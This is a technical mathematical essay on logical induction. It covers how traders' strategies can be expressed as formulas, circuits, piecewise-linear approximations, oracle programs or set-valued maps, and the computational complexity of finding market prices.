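For other traders, the fragment has to approximate products. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, found an efficient way to do this. Let g be the "tent" function 2·min(x, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it repeatedly gives a sawtooth with twice as many teeth each time. If g₁ is the tent and gᵢ is the result of applying it i times, then

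x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − gₘ(x)/4^m

differs from x² by at most 4^(−m−1) for x between 0 and 1. The sum connects 2^m + 1 evenly spaced points on the graph of x² with straight lines, and each new sawtooth adds a point halfway between every two neighbours.

At x = 0.3, the first three sawtooth values are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, so three steps give

0.3 − 0.15 − 0.05 − 0.00625 = 0.09375,

compared with the true value of 0.09. The approximation works only up to 1, and the sum of two prices can reach 2, so for a product the trader halves the sum before squaring it and multiplies the square by 4. For 0.3·0.5, the square of 0.4 comes out as 0.1625, and the product as (0.65 − 0.09375 − 0.25)/2, or about 0.1531, instead of 0.15. With three steps the error for a product of two prices is always below 0.01, the amount a trader may allow itself on day 10 if it follows the 1/n² rule.

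The number of operations a circuit needs to approximate a product grows like log(1/e), where e is the permitted error. If the factors can be as large as M, Yarotsky proves a bound of order log(1/e) + log M. (The printed formula for the product has a factor of M²/8 where the identity requires 2M².) A formula of L symbols in the full language has values of at most 10^L, so a piecewise-linear circuit of polynomial size can approximate it once its reciprocals have been replaced.

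In a piecewise-linear formula, however, each tent uses its input twice, so m nested tents contain 2^m copies of x. This is manageable for a product of prices, where an error of 1/n² takes only about n copies. But a trader that orders 4^n·p² shares at price p needs n more tents, which multiplies the number of copies by 2^n. Yarotsky's construction therefore translates formulas into piecewise-linear ones when the factors grow at most polynomially with n and there is a fixed limit on nested products. Whether other formulas can be translated remains open.

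The case of circuits with very large intermediate values also remains open. *The universal approximation power of finite-width deep ReLU networks* (2018) gives a bound on the depth needed to approximate a degree-m polynomial on the interval from −D to D, and this bound includes a term of order m²·log D. After n squarings the degree is 2^n, so the bound is not polynomial in n.

### How hard it is to find the day's prices

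The operations also affect the market maker's search for prices. Etessami and Yannakakis defined the complexity class *FIXP* in 2010 to measure how hard it is to find the points that Brouwer's theorem guarantees. In the version from *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues, 2021), a basic FIXP problem consists of a circuit with the operations +, −, ×, ÷, max and min. The circuit maps a convex region with flat sides continuously into itself, and the task is to find a point that it leaves unchanged. FIXP contains every problem that a simple, efficient reduction can convert into a basic one.

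The market maker's map, which adds each order to the price and clips the result, has this form. Its region is the cube of possible prices, and its operations are nearly the same as FIXP's.

| | Expressible features | FIXP | Piecewise-linear fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and maximum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multiplication | Any two features | Any two values | By rational constants only |
| Division | By max(1, x) | By anything that is never 0 | None |
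| Unchanged points | May all be irrational | May all be irrational | At least one is rational |

The only real difference between expressible features and the circuits that define FIXP is how they handle division. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues note that it isn't clear how to check whether a given circuit ever divides by zero, so the definition of FIXP assumes that it doesn't. Safe reciprocation makes the check unnecessary. This difference doesn't affect how hard the problem is, since Etessami and Yannakakis proved that addition, multiplication and maximum on a cube already give all of FIXP, and that adding roots doesn't enlarge it.

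Finding exact prices is as hard as any problem in FIXP. Let F be a map from the unit cube to itself, and let a trader order Fᵢ(p) − pᵢ shares of the ith sentence, where p is the list of prices. If this trader can't gain in any world, it buys a sentence only at a price of 1 and sells one only at a price of 0. But the values of F lie between 0 and 1, so the trader never buys at a price of 1 or sells at a price of 0. All its orders are therefore 0, which means p is a fixed point of F.

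Limiting strategies to short ones doesn't make the task easier. Batziou and colleagues prove that FIXP problems remain as hard when each coordinate of F is a single operation on at most two coordinates, clipped to [0, 1]. The corresponding orders are as simple as p₂·p₃ − p₁ or min(1, p₂ + p₃) − p₁. The prices of additional sentences serve as the intermediate results of a circuit.

The market maker in the existence proof has an easier task, because on day n it accepts any prices at which the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars, and these may be far from exact prices. Suppose the firm orders 0.001·(0.9 − p) shares of φ at price p. The only exact price is 90 cents. On day 10, however, the market maker may set the price at 0, because the firm then buys 0.0009 shares and gains 0.09 cents if φ is true, which is within the limit of about 0.098 cents.

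Batziou and colleagues call a point that a map moves only slightly a *weak* approximation, and a point close to one that the map leaves unchanged a *strong* approximation. A weak approximation is enough for the market maker, because if its map moves no price by more than δ, the firm gains at most δ·max(1, B) dollars per sentence, where B is a bound on the firm's orders.

Weak approximation corresponds to the class *PPAD*, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1994. It contains problems in which following a path always leads to a solution, though the path may be exponentially long. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest problems in PPAD. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that exactly finding points that piecewise-linear circuits leave unchanged also gives this same class. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues attribute the difference between FIXP and PPAD to the general multiplication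 gate.

Piecewise-linear maps have rational fixed points because the fixed points on each piece solve linear equations with rational coefficients. Mehta (2014), in *Constant Rank Bimatrix Games are PPAD-hard*, notes that the length of these solutions is polynomial in the size of the circuit. Mehta also proves that finding a fixed point is PPAD-hard even in two dimensions, whereas in one dimension bisection finds one in polynomial time. A market maker facing piecewise-linear circuits can therefore price one sentence quickly, but pricing two may already be hard.

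### Exact prices for budgeted traders

Restricting all traders to the piecewise-linear fragment would not guarantee that the market maker could always choose exact rational prices, because the budgeter multiplies each order by a factor that depends on the day's prices. Suppose a trader with $2 left orders 10p shares of φ at price p. It may lose 10p² dollars, so the division-free budget factor starts to reduce the order when p² exceeds 0.2. From there until the order reaches 0, the trader buys 20p − 50p³ shares, which is not piecewise linear.

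No other budget rule within the fragment can do the same job. The rule must leave the order at 10p while 10p² is less than 2, and limit the loss to $2 at higher prices, so the order must bend at exactly p = √0.2, which is irrational. But a piecewise-linear feature of one price, written with rational constants, can bend only where two lines with rational coefficients meet, which is always at a rational price.

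The market maker can solve this with one more approximation. Once the firm has written its strategy for day n, the market maker replaces it with a piecewise-linear strategy whose orders, at any prices, differ from the firm's by at most 2^(−n) shares in total. It then finds exact rational prices for the replacement. At these prices the replacement gains nothing in any world, so the firm's gain stays within the limit of 2^(−n) dollars.

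The earlier trader, who buys 1 − 2p² shares at price p, has an exact price of about 0.7071. On day 5, two sawtooth steps approximate p² closely enough. Between prices of 0.5 and 0.75 they give 1.25p − 0.375, so the replacement orders 1.75 − 2.5p shares, and its exact price is 0.7. On day 8 the market maker needs four steps, and the price becomes 65/92, or about 0.7065.

This replaces the search through lists of rational prices with a problem in PPAD, but it doesn't make the whole algorithm fast. The firm's strategy is already enormous before it reaches the market maker, because the budgeter has to cover every plausible combination of truth values.

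## Writing a feature as a formula or as a circuit

A trader has polynomial time to write its strategy, but the logical induction criterion doesn't limit how long it takes to calculate an order from that strategy and the day's prices. The notation affects how long both tasks take. A formula has to write out an expression again each time the expression is used, while a circuit calculates it once and reuses the result. Several of the translations between languages above work for formulas but not for all circuits, so it matters whether traders write formulas or circuits. The arguments below are original and unpublished, except for well-known facts about computation and results credited to Garrabrant and colleagues.

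### The published notation

The definition in the main text of "Logical Induction" mentions only "an algebraic expression", but an appendix gives an exact notation. There, a feature is a short program. Each line defines a variable from prices, rational numbers, the four operations and the variables on earlier lines, and the last line returns the result. One of the examples is

v₁ := p₇(φ) + p₄(ψ); v₂ := v₁ − 1; return 3·max(v₁, v₂).

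If the two prices are 80 cents and 0, then v₁ is 0.8, v₂ is −0.2, and the feature returns 2.4. This is a circuit because later lines can use v₁ any number of times. The orders for different sentences in one strategy can also share variables. Garrabrant and colleagues introduce variables mainly to save space, and mention changing the encoding as a possible variation on the theory.

An open-source Python implementation of the algorithm instead uses trees whose nodes are constants, prices, sums, products, maxima and reciprocals. To build a budget factor, the program copies the trader's order many times, and the number of copies grows exponentially with the number of sentences. With shared variables, one copy would be enough, but the number of cases to check would still grow exponentially.

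The reciprocal in such a program must be the safe version. With a plain reciprocal, a trader could order 1/(1/2 − p) shares at price p, which means buying at least two shares at any price below 50 cents and selling at least two at any price above. At every price where the order is defined, the trader would gain at least a dollar in some world, so the market maker would search forever for an acceptable price.

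### Recursive traders

The published proof that prices converge uses shared variables to keep track of the trader's holding. With b and s again standing for the buying and selling functions of today's price, the holding on day n is

Hₙ = Hₙ₋₁ + (1 − Hₙ₋₁)·b − Hₙ₋₁·s.

The previous holding appears three times, so Hₙ written as a formula contains three copies of the holding from the day before, nine of the holding from the day before that, and 3^(n−1) of the holding from day 1, which is more than a billion copies when n = 20. The circuit needs only about three lines per day. The rearranged version given earlier, b + (1 − b − s)·Hₙ₋₁, grows only linearly as a formula.

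The same kind of algebra shortens the trader from the non-dogmatism theorem, which buys one share gradually at each of a series of falling price levels. For a single level, let aᵢ be the fraction of the remaining purchase that the trader makes on day i. Garrabrant and colleagues write each day's purchase as

aᵢ·(1 − everything bought so far at this level).

The formula for each earlier purchase in the bracket contains the formulas for all those before it, so the number of copies doubles every day. The remainder can also be written as a product, because each purchase leaves a fraction 1 − aᵢ of the previous remainder. The purchase on day i is then aᵢ·(1 − a₁)·…·(1 − aᵢ₋₁), a formula whose length grows linearly with i. If every aᵢ is 1/2, the trader buys 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 shares on the first three days.

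The formula for the copying trader in the return-on-investment lemma is harder to shorten. The money the trader has left for each new investment depends on all its earlier investments that haven't settled. These may settle in any order, so no simple product gives the amount.

A different way of managing the money avoids this problem. The trader divides its dollar into two pots of 50 cents and uses them in alternate periods. A period lasts at least a day and ends only when every investment from the previous period has secured its profit. So whenever the trader returns to a pot, everything it previously paid for from that pot has settled, and the pot is full again. Within a period, the trader treats all of that period's investments as unsettled. It copies trader k on the scale

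(1/2)·(1 − αᵢ)·(1 − αᵢ₊₁)·…·(1 − αₖ₋₁),

where i is the first trader of the period and each α, the total number of shares that a trader trades, is at most 1.

The commitments in one period add up to half of 1 − (1 − αᵢ)·(1 − αᵢ₊₁)·…, so their total never exceeds 50 cents. The total is also at least half of the largest α in the period. If α stays above some positive number δ for infinitely many traders, then the total is at least δ/2 in infinitely many periods. The trader earns a guaranteed fraction of the total in each of these periods, so it exploits the market, as the lemma requires. Its strategy has a short formula if the traders it copies and their α's have short formulas too. As in the published proof, a slow search in the background determines which investments have settled.

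These proofs therefore work in either notation.

### Short circuits for very large numbers

Suppose we calculate a formula's value exactly, using fractions. Adding or multiplying two fractions gives a result with at most about as many digits as the two together. Taking a maximum adds no digits, and safe reciprocation at most turns a fraction upside down. The final value therefore has at most about as many digits as all the prices and constants in the formula combined, and the calculation takes polynomial time in their total length.

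A circuit can use the same number twice, so it can square a number in one step, and each squaring can roughly double the number of digits. Starting from 2, forty squarings give 2^(2^40), which has about 331 billion decimal digits. A program can write out this circuit as 41 lines, one for the 2 and one for each squaring. No computer could calculate such numbers exactly in time polynomial in the length of the circuit, because the number of digits to print grows exponentially with that length.

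This doesn't affect the existence proof, because the algorithm has no time limit and the calculation always ends, but it makes the algorithm even slower. Suppose a trader's order on day 10 is max(0, min(1, N)), where N is the result of squaring 2 ten times. The order is one share, but the firm's rules for bounds ignore the clipping and give a bound of N, which is 2^1024. The published algorithm then writes out more than 10^308 copies of the trader, one for each whole-dollar budget up to a number larger than N.

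A very large number can be useful to a trader even if nobody can write it out. Let N be any integer that a circuit calculates from 0 and 1 by addition, subtraction and multiplication. The feature

t = max(0, min(1, N))

is 1 if N is positive and 0 otherwise. It doesn't depend on any price, so it is continuous. A trader can order t shares of a sentence, and so buy only if N is positive, without knowing N's sign.

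Computer scientists call the problem of determining this sign *PosSLP*, short for the positivity of straight-line programs. The name comes from a 2009 paper by Eric Allender and colleagues on the complexity of numerical computation. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for PosSLP or proved that none exists.

Finding the sign of N is difficult because N may be the difference between two enormous numbers that share almost all their digits. Checking whether N is 0 is much easier. A program can do the whole calculation with remainders after division by a large random prime, and if N is not 0, the remainder is almost certainly not 0. But the remainder doesn't determine the sign. After division by 13, for example, 7 and −6 both leave remainder 7.

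Comparing sums of square roots is a simple problem of this type. The sum √5 + √6 + √18 is about 8.928198, and √4 + √12 + √12 is about 8.928203, a difference of about 0.000005. For longer sums, nobody knows whether a polynomial number of digits is always enough to tell two sums apart. A circuit can calculate 2^n digits of each root with about n steps of Heron's method, multiply the difference between the sums by a huge constant made by repeated squaring, and clip the result. The trader's order then contains the right answer, even though the trader may not have had time to calculate it.

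### Sentences that look random to traders

Suppose an efficient program writes one such circuit for each day. Let Nₙ be the integer that day n's circuit calculates, tₙ the clipped value, and φₙ the sentence "Nₙ is positive". One can prove or refute each φₙ in Peano arithmetic by calculating Nₙ, but this may take exponentially long.

If traders write circuits, the price of φₙ on day n nevertheless approaches the right answer. This follows from a theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call "affine provability induction". It concerns efficiently generated combinations of sentences whose coefficients may be expressible features, as long as the coefficients have a common bound. If each combination has the value b in every world consistent with the theory, its value at day n's prices tends to b. The combination φₙ − tₙ is worth 0 in every consistent world, so

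pₙ(φₙ) − tₙ → 0.

The price tends to 1 along the true sentences and to 0 along the false ones, possibly long before the deductive process settles them.

In the abstract of "Logical Induction", Garrabrant and colleagues claim that logical inductors learn patterns that "can be written down in polynomial time". This wording is accurate for circuits, but a program that can write down a pattern quickly may not be able to calculate it quickly.

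If traders write formulas, the argument works only when tₙ has a short formula. If PosSLP could be solved in polynomial time, a trader's program could compute tₙ while writing the strategy and put 0 or 1 in its place, so this use of circuits would give traders no advantage. Otherwise, the choice between formulas and circuits may affect the theorem about pseudorandom sentences.

In that theorem, traders use expressible features to give each sentence a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. A sequence of sentences is *pseudorandom* with frequency p if the weighted share of true sentences tends to p for every such choice of weights. A logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n then tends to p. One example in "Logical Induction" is a sequence of claims that certain extremely distant digits of π are 7. If traders can't predict these digits, the prices tend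 to 10 per cent.

Suppose that a market is a logical inductor for formulas and that the sentences φₙ are pseudorandom with frequency 1/2 for traders who write formulas. Then the prices of these sentences tend to 50 cents. The sentences are not pseudorandom for traders who write circuits, because those traders can use tₙ itself as the weight, which selects only true sentences and makes the weighted share of true sentences 1. By affine provability induction, a logical inductor for circuits would have prices that tend to the truth. This market's prices don't, so some trader who writes circuits exploits it, and the market is not a logical inductor for circuits.

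This example assumes that PosSLP is hard and also that the signs in one particular sequence of cases look random, even to traders who can read the market's prices. The second assumption doesn't follow from the first, because a problem can be hard in the worst case even though every sequence of cases that an efficient program can generate is easy to predict.

### Slow computations in the prices

One might object that polynomial-time traders already have access to the results of slow computations through the market's prices. The market has no time limit, and a trader's features can use any price the trader has time to write down.

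The prices of every logical inductor contain information that traders could not calculate themselves. Suppose a program could calculate the day's prices in polynomial time. A trader could then calculate the price of χ, the sentence equivalent to "my price today is below 50 cents", before writing its strategy. It could make the same bets as the discontinuous trader described earlier, but as fixed orders, which are continuous and so allowed. Those bets exploit every market, so no logical inductor's prices can be calculated in polynomial time.

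Some logical inductors also reveal the signs of the numbers Nₙ. Suppose we construct a market for traders who write formulas but have 2^(n²) steps on day n instead of polynomial time. For large enough n, this is long enough to calculate the exact value of a circuit with n lines. These traders can write tₙ as a plain 0 or 1, so the price of φₙ on day n tends to the truth. No polynomial-time trader who writes formulas exploits this market either. Such a trader can read the sign from the price of φₙ with a continuous threshold indicator, so it doesn't need a circuit.

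The objection is therefore right about some markets, but the two notations define the same logical inductors only if they agree on *every* market. A price can be hard to calculate without revealing the answer to another hard problem. When the algorithm constructs a market for polynomial-time traders who write formulas, none of its steps is designed to determine the sign of Nₙ before the deductive process does. Its prices might still depend on that sign in a way that lets traders learn to infer it. Even if PosSLP is hard, it remains open whether the notation changes the set of logical inductors.

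### Limiting the size of intermediate values

Traders could share expressions without using such enormous numbers. We can call a circuit *bounded* if every line's value lies between limits with at most polynomially many digits. A program can check a circuit by calculating a lower and an upper limit for each line from the limits of earlier lines. For example, prices lie between 0 and 1, and so does any value clipped to that interval. The circuit for 2^(2^n) fails this check because the number of digits doubles on every line.

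The original recursion for Hₙ passes, even though it uses the previous holding three times. If the program uses the fact that b and s lie between 0 and 1, its limits roughly triple each day, so they grow by about half a digit per day. All formulas of polynomial length pass too, because a formula of L symbols has values of at most 10^L.

A computer can approximate the value of a bounded circuit in polynomial time. Suppose no value in the circuit exceeds M in size, where M is at least 1, and the computer rounds after every operation. Each operation multiplies earlier rounding errors by at most about 2M, so L operations multiply them by at most about (2M)^L. To compensate, the computer can keep about L·log₁₀(2M) extra digits, which is a polynomial number. Bounded circuits therefore don't provide a way around the difficulty of PosSLP.

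They also answer, for this notation, the question left open above about multiplication and division. Yarotsky's sawtooth method replaces a product with a piecewise-linear circuit whose size grows in proportion to the number of digits required. Tangent lines followed by a few correction steps do the same for safe reciprocation, and the sawtooth method computes the products in those steps. After each replacement, the trader clips the result to the limits of the original line so errors can't make the values too large. With polynomially many digits of accuracy at every step, the total error on day n is at most 1/n², so the summable-error lemma applies.

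The full language, the language without division, and the piecewise-linear fragment therefore define the same logical inductors for traders that write bounded circuits. The published notation has no limit on the size of intermediate values, and this proof doesn't extend to that notation.

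## Replacing expressions with oracle programs or set-valued strategies

In every language considered so far, a trader writes an expression for a continuous function and the market evaluates it. Other designs have no such language. In an oracle inductor, traders are programs that look up prices and calculate their own orders. Abram Demski's work on "market logic" allows strategies that jump, as long as they give a set of acceptable orders at the jump. Defensive forecasting accepts any continuous strategy, and a randomised version also accepts discontinuous ones. Apart from well-known theorems, arguments below without a named source are original and unpublished.

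### An oracle that can be asked about its own users

If a trader's program could look up today's prices, those prices would depend on the program's order, which would itself depend on them. *Bounded Oracle Induction*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, handles this circularity with a *bounded reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that programs can query. A query consists of a program A and a number p. The oracle returns 1 if A outputs 1 with probability above p, and 0 if that probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, or if A runs past a fixed time limit, the oracle may return 0 or 1 at random, with any probabilities. A may itself query the oracle.

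The oracle needs this freedom at ties. Suppose a program A queries the oracle about whether A outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always returned 1, A would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always returning 0 would be wrong too. But if the oracle returns each answer half the time, A outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is a tie, so either answer is allowed. A resembles χ, the sentence equivalent to "my price today is below 50 cents". Reflective oracles exist by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to set-valued maps.

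### Trades as probability distributions

In an oracle inductor, the market on day t is a program that outputs a random string of bits. Each bit makes one sentence true or false, so a string is a world cut off after finitely many sentences. The price of a sentence B is the probability that the string makes B true. These prices respect the logical connectives from the first day, so φ and ¬¬φ have the same price.

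A trader may query the oracle only about today's or earlier prices. By repeatedly halving an interval, it can find a price to within a tenth of a cent with ten queries. It then outputs one sentence, which it may choose at random.

To turn this output into a bet, the trader and the market each spread one dollar over the worlds. If the trader puts T(x) on world x and the market puts P(x), the trader's gain in that world is

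T(x)/P(x) − 1.

A trader that outputs B spreads its dollar in the same proportions as the market, but only over worlds where B is true. If B costs 40 cents, the trader puts 2.5 times the market's stake on each of these worlds. It gains $1.50 if B is true and loses $1 otherwise, exactly as if it had spent a dollar on 2.5 shares of B.

To buy one share, the trader outputs B with probability 0.4 and a tautology with probability 0.6. Outputting the tautology copies the market's distribution, so it counts as no trade. Overall, the trader gains 60 cents if B is true and loses 40 cents otherwise. To sell a share, it outputs ¬B with probability 0.6 and a tautology with probability 0.4. The gain depends on the trader's probabilities, not on which sentence it draws.

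A trader of this kind can follow the rule "buy χ below 50 cents, sell it above" without a gradual transition between buying and selling, since it only has to check whether the price is above 0.5. At exactly 50 cents, the oracle determines how often the trader buys and how often it sells, and an even split counts as no trade.

An ordinary trader has an equivalent in this system if it meets two conditions. First, a program must be able to calculate the trader's orders in polynomial time, whereas an ordinary trader only has to write them down. Second, the trader must never risk more than a dollar a day, even if every share it bought became worthless and every share it sold paid out, and even if that combination is logically impossible.

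### Why no trader exploits an oracle inductor

The market program outputs a uniformly random string with probability 2^(−t−3). Otherwise it picks a trader and a whole-dollar budget at random, favoring traders with shorter programs and choosing a budget of b dollars with probability 2^(−b). It then draws a string from that trader's distribution. The price list is therefore a weighted average of the traders' bets, and the market needs no separate search for prices.

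Budgeting needs no division here, because a trader can lose at most a dollar a day. It trades in full until losing another dollar might put it over budget, and from then on the market replaces its output with a tautology. To check whether the trader has reached that point, a small program picks a past day and a world at random, and outputs 1 if the world was plausible that day and the trader was too close to its limit in that world. The oracle determines whether this program ever outputs 1.

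*Oracle Induction Proofs*, a companion post, proves three theorems for traders that run within the time limit:

1. If a trader exploits the market, so does a budgeted copy of it. If the trader's net worth never falls below −b, a budget of b + 3 is large enough.
2. If a budgeted trader exploits the market, so does the "supertrader", the weighted mixture of all budgeted traders.
3. The supertrader does not exploit the market.

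The third theorem holds because the market's distribution is almost the same as the supertrader's. Apart from rounding errors, P(x) is at least 1 − 2^(−t−3) times the supertrader's stake T(x), so T(x)/P(x) is at most slightly above 1. On day 5, the supertrader can gain at most 1/255 of a dollar, or about 0.4 cents, before rounding. With rounding, the proof limits the gain to 2^(−t) dollars on day t, which adds up to at most one dollar over all days.

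The posts assume the oracle exists, but a computer could in principle replace it. With a time limit there are only finitely many queries, and each program's chance of outputting 1 is a polynomial in the oracle's probabilities. The computer could therefore find consistent answers by solving finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. The resulting prices may be irrational, which the original definition of a market does not allow.

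### Two conjectures about oracle inductors

According to *Bounded Oracle Induction*, almost all the traders in the proofs of Garrabrant and colleagues stay within the limit of a dollar a day. The exceptions are the trader for conditional markets and the one for a theorem about sentences whose truth values become known before the next bet ("affine unbiasedness from feedback"). The first conjecture is that suitable replacements exist for both. If so, oracle inductors would have all the post's desired properties of a logical inductor.

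The half about conditional markets seems provable when the condition ψ is fixed. Bob copies Alice's trades in the conditional market by making conditional bets in the original one. Suppose "φ and ψ" costs 20 cents, ψ costs 50 cents, and Alice sells one share of φ at 40 cents. Bob sells one share of "φ and ψ" and buys 0.4 shares of ψ. He can lose at most 60 cents, but the rule also counts the impossible case where "φ and ψ" is true and ψ is false, in which he would lose a dollar.

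Bob can instead buy a share of "ψ and not φ" for 30 cents and sell 0.6 shares of ψ for the same amount. His gain in every world is the same as before, but the loss that counts towards the limit is now 60 cents, like Alice's. At any price, both can lose the conditional price of φ for each share of φ that Alice buys, and one minus that price for each share she sells. So if Alice stays within a dollar a day, Bob does too.

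The rest of the original proof becomes easier. "φ and ψ" never costs more than ψ in this market, so Bob doesn't need to stop buying at the cap. The uniformly random strings keep the price of ψ above 0 every day, and the non-dogmatism argument, whose trader risks only a dollar in total, keeps it from tending to 0. The price therefore stays above some fixed positive number d on all days. If a program can calculate Alice's orders in polynomial time, it can also calculate Bob's. The half of the conjecture about feedback remains open.

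The second conjecture is that some ordinary polynomial-time trader would exploit an oracle inductor that withstands every polynomial-time oracle trader, and that some polynomial-time oracle trader would exploit an ordinary logical inductor. An oracle trader has the advantage that it can choose its output at random, which lets it spread a bet over exponentially many sentences, too many for an ordinary trader to list. Ordinary traders have the advantage that they can write circuits they cannot evaluate, such as those for the signs of very large numbers. Neither advantage is known to be profitable, and nobody seems to have published a proof or a refutation of either conjecture.

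### Leaving the order open at the jump

Demski's approach keeps a market maker but relaxes continuity. A *Kakutani map* assigns a set of values to each input. Each set must be non-empty, and it must be convex, meaning that it contains every point on the line segment between any two of its members. The map's graph must also be closed, meaning that if a sequence of inputs and permitted values converges, the limiting value is permitted at the limiting input.

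The rule "buy one share below 50 cents, sell one above" permits only the order 1 at prices below 50 cents and only −1 at prices above. At exactly 50 cents, it must permit both 1 and −1 because the graph is closed, and every order in between because the set of permitted orders is convex.

If this is the only trader in χ, the price must be 50 cents. The trader would buy a full share at any lower price and sell a full share at any higher one, and the market maker can't allow either. At 50 cents the strategy doesn't determine the order, so the market maker can choose an order of 0. Suppose a second trader always buys half a share of χ. The price is still 50 cents, but the market maker has the first trader sell half a share to balance the second trader's purchase.

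Kakutani's theorem guarantees suitable prices for any number of sentences, provided that the orders are bounded. The proof has to change slightly, because adding orders to prices and clipping the result can turn a convex set into one that isn't convex. The market maker can instead apply the theorem to prices and orders together, pairing each order with the prices least favorable to the traders, which are 1 for a purchase, 0 for a sale, and any price if there is no trade. At a fixed point, the traders together buy only at 1 and sell only at 0, as before.

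A trader gains an exact threshold in place of a steep slope, but gives up control of its order at the threshold. The definition of exploitation must therefore use the orders that the market maker actually chose. If a trader counted as exploiting the market whenever *some* permitted orders made unlimited money, the rule for χ would exploit every market, because selling at exactly 50 cents is permitted and χ is false at that price. A market therefore has to record orders as well as prices.

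Computing the prices is harder than for continuous strategies. Suppose a trader buys one share of φ when the square of its price p is below 1/2 and sells one when p² is above 1/2. The only suitable price is 1/√2, which is irrational. At any rational price, the trader orders a full share and could gain at least 29 cents. The market maker's allowance of 2^(−n) dollars on day n doesn't help, because the possible gain doesn't shrink toward zero as the price approaches 1/√2. "Logical Induction" requires rational prices, so it has no suitable market for this trader.

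Demski describes the construction as a sketch with some parts undefined, and doesn't define a computable market. The market maker is assumed to know how the traders will respond to each price. The goods need not be sentences. A trader's net worth depends on market prices, and there are no plausible worlds in which to value its shares. The aim is to see which logic emerges if classical logic isn't assumed from the start.

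The sequel, *Market Logic II*, derives logical connectives from financial contracts. "G or H" pays out whichever good has the higher price, "G and H" pays out the one with the lower price, and "not G" pays a dollar minus G. A second version of "or" pays the sum of the two prices, up to a dollar. The post conjectures that these operations can approximate any contract of the kind it considers.

Traders can approximate any contract whose payoff is a continuous function of prices if they can hold fractions of several contracts, which the post allows, but the connectives alone are not enough. When every price is 0 or 1, the connectives always return 0 or 1, so no combination of them can approximate a contract that always pays 50 cents. A trader can get that payoff by holding half of a contract that always pays $1. Robert McNaughton proved in 1951 that these connectives produce exactly the continuous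 piecewise-linear functions with integer coefficients and values between 0 and 1. Any non-negative continuous piecewise-linear function with rational coefficients is a sum of fractions of such functions, so a portfolio of contracts can reproduce it, which brings the market back to the piecewise-linear fragment.

### Forecasts without a language

In defensive forecasting, the sceptic's continuous function doesn't have to be written in a particular language, because the forecaster faces only one sceptic. For a yes-or-no outcome, the forecaster can find a suitable probability by bisection. This requires evaluating the sceptic's function, just as the market has to evaluate expressible features. *Defensive forecasting* uses ten bisection steps in its experiments.

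The paper also discusses a sequence due to Philip Dawid that works like χ, in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The forecasts approach 0.5, as a logical inductor's prices for χ do. They are badly calibrated, because every forecast below 0.5 is followed by a 1 and every other forecast by a 0. But no continuous test can detect this miscalibration, and neither can an observer who measures forecasts with finite precision. The paper conjectures that every natural result of classical probability theory has a continuous betting strategy behind it.

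The method needs slightly less than full continuity. *Predictions as statements and decisions* gives a 2004 result by Akimichi Takemura that only requires the sceptic's gain to be *lower semicontinuous*, meaning that its value at a jump is no higher than the values nearby. For example, a sceptic might buy one share at any price below 50 cents and sell one at any price above. Just below 50 cents, this sceptic loses about 50 cents if the outcome is 0, and just above, about 50 cents if it is 1. The rule is therefore allowed only if the sceptic agrees to lose at least 50 cents when the price is exactly 50 cents, whatever the outcome. The forecaster can then guarantee that the sceptic loses by announcing 0.5.

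### Randomised forecasts

*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) handles arbitrary jumps by randomising the forecast. Against the same sceptic, the forecaster can announce 0.4999 or 0.5001 with equal probability. The sceptic buys at the lower forecast and sells at the higher one. Buying gains 0.5001 if the outcome is 1 and loses 0.4999 if it is 0, while selling does the reverse. The sceptic's average gain is therefore 0.0001 whichever outcome occurs.

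The general proof makes the sceptic's strategy continuous by averaging its values at nearby forecasts. In this example, the averaged strategy falls in a straight line from 1 at 0.4999 to −1 at 0.5001, which is a rescaled version of the continuous threshold indicator that an ordinary trader would use. The forecaster finds the point where the averaged strategy is zero, which is 0.5, and chooses randomly among the nearby forecasts, using the averaging weights at that point as probabilities. The sceptic's average gain on day n stays below a fixed multiple of 2^(−n), similar to the allowance in the construction of a logical inductor.

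Averages don't rule out a lucky sceptic, so Vovk also lets the forecaster bet against the random number generator. For any ε above 0, the forecaster can ensure that the sceptic's capital stays at most 1 + ε times the capital from these side bets. So the sceptic can get rich only if the generator produces numbers that don't look random. The forecasts that the forecaster randomly chooses among can be arbitrarily close together, and two are enough for a yes-or-no outcome.

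This result doesn't extend directly to sentences about prices. In Vovk's game, the outcome is fixed before the generator picks a forecast, whereas the truth of χ depends on the price drawn. If the price is 0.4999, χ is true and the sceptic has bought it. If the price is 0.5001, χ is false and the sceptic has sold it. The sceptic gains 50.01 cents either way. Arithmetic can express a sentence like χ about the result if a program generates the random numbers. Coin flips would avoid this problem, because arithmetic can't refer to them, but then the market wouldn't be a computable sequence of prices.

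### Comparison with expressible features

Defensive forecasting has produced practical methods. The 2025 tutorial *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* uses it to derive simple algorithms for online learning, calibration, combining expert advice and conformal prediction, which attaches error margins to predictions. But in the games it studies, the forecaster learns each outcome immediately after making the forecast. A logical inductor must price sentences that may stay unsettled for years or forever, and most of the theorems about logical inductors concern those prices.

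| | Expressible features | Oracle programs | Kakutani maps | Defensive forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rules | Only with a slope | Exact; the oracle may randomise at a tie | Exact; the market maker chooses the order at a tie | With a slope, or exact against randomised forecasts |
| Computing prices | Search through rational prices | Computable given the oracle | No algorithm defined; some cases have no rational price | Bisection for a yes-or-no outcome |
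| Who evaluates the strategy | The market | The trader, within its time limit | The market maker | The forecaster |
| Theorems known to hold | All those in "Logical Induction" | No exploitation; most others through translated traders | Existence of prices | No growth in the sceptic's capital; calibration under continuous tests |
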